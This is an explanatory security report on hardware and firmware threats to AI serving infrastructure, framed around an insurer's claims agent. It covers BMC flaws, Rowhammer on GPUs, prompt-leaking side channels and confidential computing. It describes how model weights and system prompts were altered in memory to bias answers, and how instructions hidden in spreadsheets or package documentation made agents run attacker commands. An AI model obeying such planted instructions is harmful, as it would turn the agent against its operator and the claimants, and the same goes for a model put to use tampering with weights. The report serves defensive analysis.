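If the insurer suspects an intrusion, its staff will probably wipe the disk and reinstall the operating system. Neither this nor replacing the disk affects the BMC, which keeps its firmware, settings and accounts in separate storage. A firmware update can also fail unnoticed, because the administrator usually relies on the BMC to report its own version. The iLOBleed malware, which researchers found on HPE servers in 2021, simulated updates and remained in place. Rewriting the storage chip with external equipment or replacing the board is more reliable.

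Security tools miss all this because they run on the operating system, and the BMC is effectively a second computer beneath it. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) adds that AI clusters connect thousands of servers through shared management networks, so compromising one BMC may let an attacker compromise others.

An intruder can also move from the operating system to the BMC. Many servers have an internal channel that lets system software manage the BMC without a password. An intruder with full control of the operating system can use this channel to create a BMC account or install new firmware. Moore notes that companies that rent out whole servers disable the channel because otherwise any customer could take over the BMC.

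A BMC may not be separate on the network either. It can have its own network port or share the server's. If it shares, it is subject to whatever rules the network staff wrote for the server, even if their diagram shows a separate management network. An administrator can switch some models between the two arrangements with a command.

### Known flaws and real attacks

NVIDIA's security researchers tested baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), whose firmware many server makers use. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities they found and nine working exploits they wrote, which they presented in 2023. One flaw let an attacker run code during login, before giving a valid password. The exploits were easier to write because the firmware lacked defences against memory attacks, though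 such defences have been standard in ordinary software for years.

The team then used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the server's startup settings and get into its operating system without an account. Secure boot, which is supposed to stop unauthorised software from starting, was off on this machine, but the team also showed that the BMC could turn it off by writing directly to the server's startup storage. AMI has since fixed the flaws, although each customer still has to install the update.

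Moore's results from August 2026 cover far more manufacturers. He reported 123 confirmed findings and rated 9 of them critical and 14 high. Most require a valid login, but four sequences of flaws, in software from three suppliers, work without one. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists Dell, HPE, Supermicro, AMI, Fujitsu and H3C as affected, along with OpenBMC, an open-source package that several manufacturers build on. Moore runs runZero, which sells software for finding exposed devices and so gains from the attention, but he also published the scanner behind his figures.

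| Devices Moore scanned | On the public internet | Inside company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-management devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open to attack without a login, through flaws known before | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Open to attack without a login, including the new flaws | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Reveal a password hash to anyone who asks | 18.6% | 47.4% |

The internet column understates the problem because its total includes about 28,000 addresses belonging to decoys, which researchers set up to attract attackers and Moore didn't test. Without them, the 22.9% becomes roughly 29%, about the same as inside company networks. This suggests that devices behind a company firewall are no better maintained, though they are harder to reach.

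Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) reveal password hashes because IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers, requires them to send a user's hash before verifying the login. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker who has one can test guesses against it on another computer without triggering a lockout. Dan Farmer published this weakness in 2013. No update can remove it while the device follows the specification, so the practical remedies are to turn IPMI off or to use passwords too long to guess.

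Moore found so much partly because language models did a large share of the work. His project used 38 billion tokens in a month and unpacked 282 versions of firmware from 40 suppliers. It also produced 396 write-ups of failed experiments, so a person still had to sort real flaws from plausible mistakes. Attackers can buy the same models, so obscure firmware will probably protect its owners less than it used to.

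The tools that manage BMCs in bulk also have flaws. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed that users allowed to deploy a server through Ironic, its tool for provisioning physical machines, could send raw commands to that server's BMC. In September, NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in software that automates the management of physical servers. According to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026), the most severe, rated 9.8 out of 10, was a password or key built into the program.

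Criminals have attacked BMCs for years. Moore reports that attackers used an HPE flaw in 2017 and 2018. Attackers also installed JungleSec ransomware through BMCs in 2018. On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an AMI flaw, CVE-2024-54085, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use (CISA, 2025). Eclypsium, which discovered the flaw, notes in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC flaw on the list.

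That flaw lets an attacker skip the login on Redfish, the modern replacement for IPMI, and take control of the server. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* names HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo as affected and says AMI released a fix in March, three months before the warning. The listing doesn't mean anyone used the flaw to alter an AI model. In the earlier cases where the purpose is known, the attackers wanted either to get a ransom or to wipe disks.

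Moore advises disabling IPMI and using only Redfish, closing the internal channel from the operating system, giving every device a unique username and password, and isolating BMCs on the network. Redfish is still the better choice, but the AMI flaw shows that it also needs isolation and timely updates. NVIDIA also recommends asking suppliers how they build, test and maintain BMC firmware, which is best done before signing the contract.

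### Changing a model while it runs

In work with NVIDIA made public on 29 October 2026, Eclypsium altered a model's weights in the memory of a running server, which ordinary ransomware gangs have had no reason to do. A company may verify the weights file before loading it, but the model runs from the copy in memory. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls this difference an "integrity gap". A sufficiently privileged component can change the weights or the system prompt after all the usual checks have passed.

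The attacker in this scenario already has a great deal of access. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker must control either the BMC or a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processors, and certain protections must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

In Eclypsium's demonstration, one model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan after the change. In the other case, the model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) adds that the attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing, though this presumably excludes the time needed to get control of the BMC or DPU.

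Subtler changes may be more useful to an attacker. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes the report's example of a coding model that becomes slightly more likely to choose an unsafe software component. Similarly, the claims agent might become slightly more likely to accept one plumbing firm's estimates, while its other answers would look normal.

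Lyngaas (2026) first reported the work for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. CNN asked two independent hardware security experts to review the work, and both considered it credible. NVIDIA responded that the industry already knows about such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. Both views can be right. The demonstration shows what a privileged attacker can do to a model's answers, but how many real servers are open to it depends on how often operators leave the protections off.

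Moore's work partly supports NVIDIA's position. He found that moving from BMC firmware into the server's memory was the hardest part of an attack, and that a server can block it with an IOMMU, a circuit that limits which memory each device may reach. But a server's protections may not stay on. NVIDIA's own researchers used a BMC to disable secure boot, and a BMC can change other startup settings too. Such a change usually needs a restart, which an alert administrator could notice.

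Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result, since its platform monitors BMCs, accelerators and AI servers. It had also joined NVIDIA's programme for startups the previous December (Eclypsium, 2025). This doesn't undermine the demonstration, because NVIDIA gains little from publicity about attacks on its own equipment, but it is a reason to be careful with any suggestion that such attacks are common.

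The insurer could periodically compare the weights in memory with the original file, but a compromised server might return a false result. It would catch a broad change more reliably by running a fixed set of old claims through the agent and comparing the answers with those from a separate machine, though this could still miss a change that affects only one plumbing firm. Reloading the model removes an alteration in memory, but an attacker who still controls the BMC can make it again.

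### What checks on hardware can prove

Secure boot is a chain of checks at startup. The first program is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. It verifies the digital signature on the next program before running it, and that program verifies the one after. Caliptra, an open design for a chip's security core, runs its permanent code first, then a small loader, then the main firmware. NCC Group (2023) spent 30 working days reviewing Caliptra, and the developers fixed every problem NCC Group reported. Fixing any flaw left in the permanent code would require replacing the chip.

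Secure boot depends on its signing keys staying secret. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) describes devices that manufacturers had shipped with a test key whose secret half had leaked, so attackers could sign malicious code and secure boot would accept it. Secure boot also checks software only when the machine starts, so it would not have detected Eclypsium's change to the weights.

A device that uses signed firmware accepts an update only if it carries the manufacturer's signature, so someone who breaks into a download site can't just replace the file. Some devices check less than their owners believe. Moore found update routines that relied on a checksum, which detects accidental damage but is something any attacker can recalculate. In one product, the key for checking signatures was in a file that a user could replace.

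A real signature check can also be flawed. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* reports Binarly's finding that attackers could install malicious BMC firmware on Supermicro boards without triggering the checks designed to block it. Attackers first needed administrator access to the BMC, but the firmware then made that access permanent. The article also raises the possibility that malicious images could come through the supplier's own update servers.

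Attestation lets an outsider check a machine without trusting what it displays. A verifier sends the device a fresh random number. The device computes hashes (short fingerprints) of its firmware and settings, then signs them together with the random number, using a secret key installed at the factory. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the manufacturer's published values. The random number prevents the device from replaying an old, clean result. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* documents a standard way to request this evidence from its DPUs.

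Comparing measured hashes with the correct values would have been a much better test of the HPE servers with iLOBleed than checking the version number on the screen, provided that a component outside the malware's control took the measurements. But the hashes describe only what the device measured at the time, which usually doesn't include the weights in memory an hour later. They also wouldn't reveal bits changed by Rowhammer, which alters rows of memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones. A chip with a backdoor in its original design would pass, because the "correct" values already include the backdoor.

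Checking that a device is genuine also depends on the factory key staying secret. In October 2026 an attacker stole the key used to prove that Keystone's hardware wallets (small devices for storing cryptocurrency) are genuine. Someone with that key could build counterfeits that pass the official check. The Hacker News reports that Keystone will destroy 18,835 wallets. The same theft from an accelerator maker would be far more expensive to fix. Confidential computing, hardware isolation meant to protect data from the machine's operator, relies on similar keys.

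An insurer with its own servers can run attestation itself, but someone has to update the list of correct values after every firmware release. If it rents machines, it needs the cloud company to expose the evidence. If it uses a public API, it cannot tell whether an attested server handled a particular claim.

A hardware bill of materials lists a server's components and where they came from. The manufacturer can record the parts at the factory and sign the record, and the buyer's software can compare it with the parts that arrive. A NIST practice guide uses tools of this kind from Dell, HPE and Intel, and one from the US National Security Agency. These tools are good at detecting a network card swapped in transit, but much weaker against a part that was already bad when the manufacturer recorded it, or a counterfeit that copies a genuine serial number.

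The list is probably most useful when news of a flaw arrives. If it records the supplier of the BMC firmware as well as the server's brand, the insurer can find every server with AMI firmware in minutes. But suppliers often treat their own suppliers' names as trade secrets, so buyers may have to negotiate for them.

### When the hardware stops arriving

The insurer may be unable to get genuine accelerators because a few companies control the hardest stages of production. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates most leading accelerators, including those designed by NVIDIA, AMD and Google. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory placed beside them. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An earthquake or a blockade could therefore hold up several competing brands at once.

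Firmware updates can also end for equipment that the insurer already owns. Of the 694 servers that Moore found with factory passwords, 269 ran the last version of the BMC firmware that HPE released for that generation. Their owners had kept up with updates, and no newer version was available. A server can process claims for years after its maker stops releasing fixes, so the threat model should include the end-of-support date as well as the delivery date.

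Governments can also interrupt supply. The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to export NVIDIA's H20, and three months later NVIDIA announced that the government would grant such licences. These controls could affect an insurer in London, even though it is not their target, through an overseas office or a cloud company that comes under investigation.

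Export-control enforcement can be unpredictable. US officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, over suspected chip smuggling. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that NVIDIA's general counsel called a senior Commerce Department official about the case in 2025. Staff at the department's export-control bureau reportedly faced limits on their inquiries afterwards, and the Justice Department eventually asked the bureau to pause its case. A customer of such a company would have had difficulty telling whether its capacity was at risk.

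### Location checks and remote disabling

Smuggling led members of the US Congress to propose the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would require export-controlled accelerators to have a way of verifying their location within six months of the bill becoming law. Sellers would have to report chips they learned had been diverted, and the Commerce Department would study further security mechanisms. Buyers should check the bill's current status and wording before signing a long contract, since amendments could change which chips it covers and who runs the checks.

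The simplest location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures the round trip. If the trip takes *t* seconds and *c* is the speed of light, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away. A reply in 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 km, or about 1,000 km if the signal travels through optical fibre. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a smuggler can't fake a quick reply from a distant country without copying the chip's key to a computer near the server.

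Supporters consider location checks a modest measure because they reveal only a chip's rough region and don't require access to what it is computing. The checks also use the same kind of signing key as attestation. Opponents worry about who would collect the data and whether foreign customers might switch to other suppliers. They also doubt that the checks would catch determined smugglers, who could disconnect the chips from the internet. That objection is weaker if the rules treat a chip's failure to respond as a reason to investigate. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software that can show data-centre operators where their accelerators are, which suggests that the dispute is more about whether location checks should be compulsory than whether they can work.

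Remote disabling is more contentious. The ability to switch off a smuggled chip would give a government or manufacturer a much stronger deterrent than a location report. But the same command could switch off a legitimate customer's chip through a mistake, a stolen key or a political dispute. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, since foreign buyers would dislike them, but the technical objection is sound. The industry has a poor record of securing similar controls in BMCs, which have let strangers switch off servers without a password.

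A remote switch could let someone who stole the manufacturer's keys shut down the insurer's machines. If the law ever requires such a switch, the insurer will want to know who can send the command, how many people must approve it, and how long a disabled machine takes to recover.

### Second suppliers

The usual answer to a shortage is a second supplier, but it may depend on the same companies as the first. If the insurer buys half its servers from HPE and half from Lenovo, a flaw in AMI's firmware can affect both. Switching from NVIDIA to AMD changes the chip designer, but the same foundry makes the chips. Two model providers may rent from the same cloud company. The bill of materials shows which companies the two supply chains share.

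Changing accelerators also takes work. The serving software may need changes, and the same weights can give slightly different answers on different chips, so the insurer would have to repeat its tests of payments and prompt injection. A contract with a second supplier is a weak backup if the insurer has never run its system on that supplier's hardware. Running a small share of real claims there every month would cost more, but it would reveal problems before an emergency.

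Spares can replace broken parts for a while, but they age in storage and also need firmware updates. The insurer could also keep a smaller model that runs on ordinary processors, or enough trained staff to handle urgent claims by hand. Staff are slow and expensive, but they don't depend on a foundry in Taiwan, so a customer with a burst pipe can still be paid the same week.

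## How attackers disturb or read accelerators while they run

A genuine accelerator with clean firmware can still compute wrongly or leak information, particularly if other customers also run programs on it. On a rented machine, another customer might corrupt the claims agent's model, take over the server, or work out what a claimant wrote. Most of these attacks don't require a supplier's signing key or an administrator's password, and the attacker usually works remotely.

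### How Rowhammer changes a bit

Accelerators keep models in DRAM, the same basic type of memory as in a laptop. Each cell stores one bit as a small electrical charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory regularly refreshes every row of cells by reading its contents and writing them back. In GDDR6, the DRAM on many workstation accelerators, each row needs a refresh at least every 32 milliseconds.

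Memory has to activate a whole row to read one cell, and each activation slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. A periodic refresh normally restores the charge before any data changes. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates the same rows so often between refreshes that a bit in a neighbouring row changes. Memory has become easier to disturb as manufacturers have packed the cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites a fall in the number of activations needed to change a bit, from about 139,000 in the older DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4.

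Ordinary access controls don't prevent this, because the attacker's program reads only its own rows. Memory makers have added a defence that detects rows activated unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers activate decoy rows to hide the ones used in the attack.

### One bit in one weight

Many models store each weight in 16 bits. In the FP16 format, one bit holds the sign *s*, five bits hold an exponent *e*, and ten bits hold a fraction *f* from 0 to 1,023. The value of an ordinary number is (−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024).

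A weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 14 (01110 in binary) and a fraction of zero. If the leading exponent bit changes to 1, the stored exponent becomes 30 (11110) and the weight becomes 2^15.

| Bit that changes | New value of a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.5005 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Each layer of a model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A weight that is 65,536 times too large can dominate the sum, and the following layers then receive a meaningless total.

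The most damaging bit flip, which turns a weight's highest exponent bit from 0 to 1, is also easy to cause. Hu, Brown and colleagues found in *GDDRHammer* that more than 80% of the flips on their cards turned a 0 into a 1. Nearly all weights are between −2 and 2, where the highest exponent bit is 0. BF16, a format common in language models, has a longer exponent than FP16, so the same flip multiplies a weight by 2^128. Models stored as small integers are less fragile because integers have no exponent, although the scaling factors stored with them often have one.

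Lin, Qu and Saileshwar reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percentage points by changing a single bit in each. They didn't test a language model. A similar loss of accuracy would probably make the claims agent write nonsense. That would interrupt payments but also alert the staff, so a fraudster would gain more by taking over the machine.

### From a damaged model to a captured server

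GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation model with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. The attack changed eight bits across four banks, or sections, of the memory. Error correction had to be off, and the attacker had to run a program on the card with ordinary user rights, taking turns with the victim's program.

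All the later attacks also require the attacker to run code on the accelerator. A claimant who can only email the insurer can't control which rows the memory activates, so the Rowhammer threat comes mainly from other customers of a shared machine or from an intruder who can already run programs.

The researchers notified NVIDIA in January 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in July NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the memory can find and repair a changed bit. AMD's *GPUHammer* recommended the same feature for AMD's GDDR6 products.

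In 2026 three teams attacked a more valuable target, the accelerator's page tables. These translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations, and so keep programs out of each other's memory. If a changed bit makes an attacker's page-table entry point to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that table and reach any part of the accelerator's memory.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, attacked an NVIDIA A6000 GPU with error correction (ECC) turned off. They stole secret keys from NVIDIA's encryption software and copied the weights of a language model. They also altered one instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's mathematics library held in the GPU's memory, which cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Comparing the model's weights with the original file would not have detected this, because the weights hadn't changed.

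The researchers then took over the host computer, even though its IOMMU, which restricts devices' access to memory, was on. The IOMMU has to let the accelerator write to some of the NVIDIA driver's data, which the driver trusts. By corrupting that data, they made the driver, which runs with high privileges, write to memory it shouldn't, and gained full administrator access.

Hu and colleagues used a more direct attack that works only when the IOMMU is off. They changed a page-table entry to point to the host's memory instead of the accelerator's. This gave an ordinary user's program read and write access to all of the host's memory after 63 seconds on average, not counting an earlier search for suitable bits. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU is off in the default BIOS settings, so this requirement does little to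 limit the attack.

The same team also provided the best evidence of how common the weakness is. They could change bits on 16 of 17 A6000 cards, with between 233 and 4,051 changes per gigabyte. They could not change any bits on the eight cards from the next generation, Ada.

The *GeForge* attack, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, also needed the IOMMU to be off to reach the host. It targeted a higher level of the page tables and added a consumer card, the GeForce RTX 3060, to the cards attacked. Tom's Hardware reports that it changed 1,171 bits on that card and 202 on an A6000.

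NVIDIA again advised Hu and colleagues to turn on ECC, which would have stopped all the attacks published up to then. After hearing about GPUBreach in November 2025, NVIDIA said it might update its notice, and Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty. ECC uses about 6% of the memory on these cards and can slow them by up to 10%, so many owners had a reason to leave it off. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default, and consumer cards like the RTX 3060 don't offer it.

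### What error correction stops

With ECC on, these cards store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit changes, the memory uses the extra byte to find and repair it. If two bits change in the same 16 bytes, the memory detects an error but can't locate it. Three changes can look like a single error in a fourth bit, in which case the memory flips that correct bit and reports a successful repair.

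The early attacks changed so few bits that two almost never fell in the same 16 bytes. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) changed far more, between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off, approaching the worst results for ordinary computer memory. They took over an A6000 without ECC in about a minute, compared with almost 22 hours using the 2025 method.

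They then turned ECC on and attacked four banks of an A6000, causing 94 double errors and one silent triple error. A double error stops every program on the card and requires a reset. With roughly one double error an hour and about 18 minutes for each recovery, a shared server would be down for about five and a half hours a day. Repeated double errors can also use up the card's spare rows. The test card flagged itself as defective within 18 hours, which would make it eligible for replacement. An attack like this could therefore leave an insurer waiting for new hardware.

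Both types of error also let the researchers take over the host. The double-error attack works only if the IOMMU is off. The card keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds after the error, and the attack needs less than one millisecond. The triple error worked even with the IOMMU on, because the card reported nothing unusual and kept running. Finding suitable bits took about four days, but the attack itself took less than two minutes.

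The researchers showed this takeover with ECC enabled on only one card, the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes it as working on four cards with ECC enabled. The researchers rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let them enable ECC.

| Attack | Cards on which bits changed | Protections that were on | Most serious result |
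|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Neither ECC nor IOMMU needed to be defeated | Ruined image-recognition models |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | IOMMU | Control of the host |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | None of the two | Control of the host |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | None of the two | Control of the host |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | ECC and IOMMU, on the A6000 | Control of the host |

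According to OSG (2026), which advises research centres that share computing power, NVIDIA's new guidance from August 2026 recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, reviewing who shares each accelerator, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone won't fix the problem. Using ECC with the IOMMU is worthwhile because it blocks everything in the table except GPUThor's rare triple error.

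Monitoring corrected errors is useful because a burst of them may be the first sign of an attack. But Lin, Qu and colleagues found that the card's count of them becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a triple error doesn't trigger the replacement of a damaged row. They consider the real solution to be stronger error correction and better defences inside the memory chips, but a customer can't add either to a card it already owns.

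### Which accelerators are at risk

These teams changed bits only on cards from Ampere, an NVIDIA generation from 2020. The large accelerators that run leading language models mostly use HBM, which stacks memory chips beside the processor. No GPU attack had changed a bit in HBM when GPUThor was published.

| Memory | Examples | Results up to GPUThor |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 on some Ampere cards | RTX A4000 to A6000, RTX 3060 | Bits changed |
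| GDDR6 or GDDR6X on other cards | A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 | No changes found |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | A30, A100 | No changes found |
| HBM3 and HBM3e | H100, H200, B200 | Not tested |
| GDDR7 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Not tested |

The A100 result comes from the website for GPUHammer, whose method was much weaker than GPUThor's. A negative result may mean that a card has better defences, or only that the attack pattern didn't suit it. Earlier researchers used specialised test equipment to change bits in HBM2 chips, so stacked memory isn't inherently immune. The newest types of stacked memory correct some errors inside the chip, but a similar feature hasn't protected DDR5, the current memory for ordinary computers.

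An insurer that uses a public API is therefore probably at less risk from Rowhammer than one that runs a small model on a cheap rented A6000. Before renting, an insurer could ask the cloud company which card it would get, whether ECC and the IOMMU are on, and whether other customers use the same card. The memory type alone doesn't show whether a card is vulnerable, since GPUThor didn't affect the A10, which also has GDDR6.

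### How shared machines reveal prompts

An attacker may prefer to read the claims agent's data without changing anything. One way to do this is through a side channel, an unintended signal, such as timing or power use, that reveals what a system is processing. Encryption often does not remove these signals.

Caching can leak information about prompts through response times. When a prompt begins with the same tokens as a recent one, serving software can reuse its earlier calculations, so the first word of the reply arrives sooner. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess and time the response. A quick response suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The attacker can then extend the guess a little at a time.

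The insurer's system prompt would be the easiest part to confirm because it comes first in every request. To confirm a claimant's details, which come later, the attacker would have to guess everything before them correctly. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University detected caches shared between customers at seven commercial providers, including OpenAI. Providers can prevent this leak by giving each customer a separate cache, but this saves less computation than sharing one.

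The accelerator also has a hardware cache, a small, fast memory between its processors and the DRAM. Programs that share the chip compete for space in this cache, so one program can time its own reads to estimate when and how heavily another is using memory. Published attacks of this kind have mostly recovered facts about a model, such as its structure, which are less useful for fraud than a customer's bank details.

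Data left in memory can reveal text more directly. If an accelerator doesn't clear its memory between programs, the next program can read what the last one left there. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits published LeftoverLocals, an attack that recovered a language model's replies to another user this way. It affected some accelerators from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not the NVIDIA devices the researchers tested. The fix is simply to clear the memory before anyone else uses it, but the insurer depends on the chip's maker and the cloud company to do so.

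An attacker who can only watch the network may still learn the subject of a conversation. Many services send a reply a few tokens at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet. In November 2025 Microsoft published Whisper Leak, which used these patterns to identify conversations about a chosen subject, such as money laundering. It worked well against most of the 28 models Microsoft tested. It didn't recover the prompts, but the subject alone can be sensitive, for example if a claimant is asking about cover for a psychiatric illness.

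Some providers responded by adding random padding to their replies. The insurer can protect its claims agent even more easily by requesting each reply in one piece, since nobody is watching the words appear on a screen. An eavesdropper would then see little more than the reply's total length and how long it took.

### What confidential computing protects

An insurer that rents accelerators might want confidential computing because the cloud company's administrators could otherwise read customer records in memory. NVIDIA introduced it with the H100, its successor to the A100 data-centre accelerator.

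*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, reconstructs how it works on that chip, since NVIDIA has published few details. The insurer's software runs in a virtual machine whose memory the main processor encrypts. The virtual machine checks the accelerator's attestation report and establishes secret keys with the accelerator. Data then crosses the connection between the processor and the accelerator encrypted. The design assumes that an attacker may control the host's operating system, its baseboard management controller (BMC) and that connection.

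Data inside the accelerator is unencrypted because the chip has to calculate with it. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that the H100 uses access controls to block the host from a region that can cover about 90% of the accelerator's memory. The accelerator also clears its memory before another customer can use it, which prevents leaks like LeftoverLocals.

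NVIDIA's design does not promise availability, because whoever controls the host can still switch the machine off. The design's threat model also excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the connections inside, on the grounds that this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

Confidential computing also doesn't protect the insurer from its own application. If the claims agent reads a hidden instruction in a plumber's estimate, the hardware hides that instruction from the cloud company, but the model may still follow it. An intruder who gets inside the virtual machine can use everything in it, including the accelerator.

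### Cheap devices on the memory bus

Two attacks published in autumn 2025 showed that physical attacks are less demanding than many customers assumed. In both, researchers put a small device between the main processor and its memory modules, where the data is encrypted but the traffic is accessible without opening a chip.

A team led by KU Leuven in Belgium built Battering RAM, a device costing about $50, for servers with DDR4 memory. It behaves normally while the server starts and passes its checks. Later it redirects some memory addresses, so the attacker can capture encrypted data and write it back later or to a different location. The team used it to defeat protections from Intel and AMD.

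TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company, carried out a similar attack on newer servers with DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack only observes memory traffic. The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted result, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret attestation keys. An attacker with such a key can produce valid-looking evidence that an unprotected machine is secure. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines confidential computing on NVIDIA's accelerators, which relies on the main processor for half of its protection.

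Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is consistent with their documentation, but it limits what the insurer can conclude from an attestation report. The report is good evidence against an attack by a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but much weaker evidence against one by a technician who has had an hour alone in the server room. Guards, cameras and strict access rules make such physical access less likely at a large cloud company, while a small hosting firm in another country may offer only the report.

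### Why secrecy does not imply integrity

Encryption keeps people from reading data, but by itself it doesn't show whether someone has changed the data. Suppose a server keeps an AI agent's £200 payment limit in encrypted memory. If an attacker alters the encrypted bits without the key, the limit will decrypt to a random number, which might be higher. An attacker who saved the encrypted value last month, when the limit was £500, can restore that limit by putting the old value back.

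Preventing the first attack requires a check value that only the key's owner can compute, and preventing the second also requires a record of which version is current. Intel's early protected memory had both but covered only a small area. When Intel and AMD extended encryption to a server's whole memory, they left out full protection against reuse of old values because it would have slowed memory too much and taken up too much space. Battering RAM exploited that omission.

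Rowhammer is a threat to integrity because it changes a memory location without writing to it, while the access controls on an H100 decide which programs may read or write each location. Nobody has shown such an attack on an H100, and a customer in confidential mode normally has the whole accelerator, so no other customer would be on the chip to carry one out. The protection would then come from not sharing the chip, which the insurer could also arrange without confidential computing.

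For the claims agent, a wrong payment may be as serious as a leaked record. A supplier's promise that "your data stays encrypted" covers only the leak. The insurer should also ask how the machine detects changed data, and keep enforcing payment limits on a separate computer.

### Evidence from outside laboratories

No one has publicly reported a Rowhammer attack on an accelerator outside research. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* said in July 2025 that attackers weren't exploiting GPUHammer. Criminals don't seem to have used Rowhammer much against ordinary computers either, more than ten years after its discovery. They generally have easier options, such as a stolen password or an unpatched server.

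The lack of reported attacks is only moderately reassuring, because most victims wouldn't recognise one. An accelerator that crashes from a double error looks faulty, and an administrator will probably reset it or send it back. The attacks are also becoming easier to copy. The code for GPUBreach and GDDRHammer is public, and the code for GPUThor was planned for release on 15 November 2026.

The Stanford and Microsoft researchers found side-channel leaks in commercial services that people were already using. There is no public evidence that criminals exploited these leaks, but an eavesdropper leaves almost no trace. The known physical attacks on confidential computing, by contrast, were all demonstrations by researchers on servers they could open.

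## Attack paths that combine prompts and hardware

A fraudster who can only email the insurer can't carry out a Rowhammer attack, because that takes a program running on the accelerator. But if the claims agent can run programs, an email might get it to run the fraudster's program. An attack can also start in the hardware, with a memory fault that changes how the model treats the next email. Researchers have tested most steps of such attack paths separately but rarely in sequence, so a path can look well documented even if nobody has tested it from start to finish.

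### From an email to the server

So far the claims agent can look up records and issue payments, but it can't run code. Suppose the developers give it a tool to write and run short programs so that it can add up a spreadsheet of damaged stock. An attacker could then hide an instruction in the spreadsheet that makes the agent run a program the attacker chose. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a comparable flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Text in a project's files, such as the documentation for a third-party package, made the assistant run the attacker's commands during routine coding.

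Agents usually run such programs in a container, which restricts what a program can reach but shares the machine's operating system with other containers. In 2025 the security company Wiz published a flaw in NVIDIA's container software that let a malicious container take over the whole machine. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw. The GPUBreach attack by Lin and colleagues also took over the whole machine, using Rowhammer on a card with error correction off. An intruder who controls the machine can often create an account on its baseboard management controller (BMC) through the internal channel that Moore described. Eclypsium changed a model's weights in memory from a BMC, with certain protections off.

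Each step has therefore worked, but under different conditions and on different machines. No one has publicly demonstrated the whole path from a hidden instruction to a BMC.

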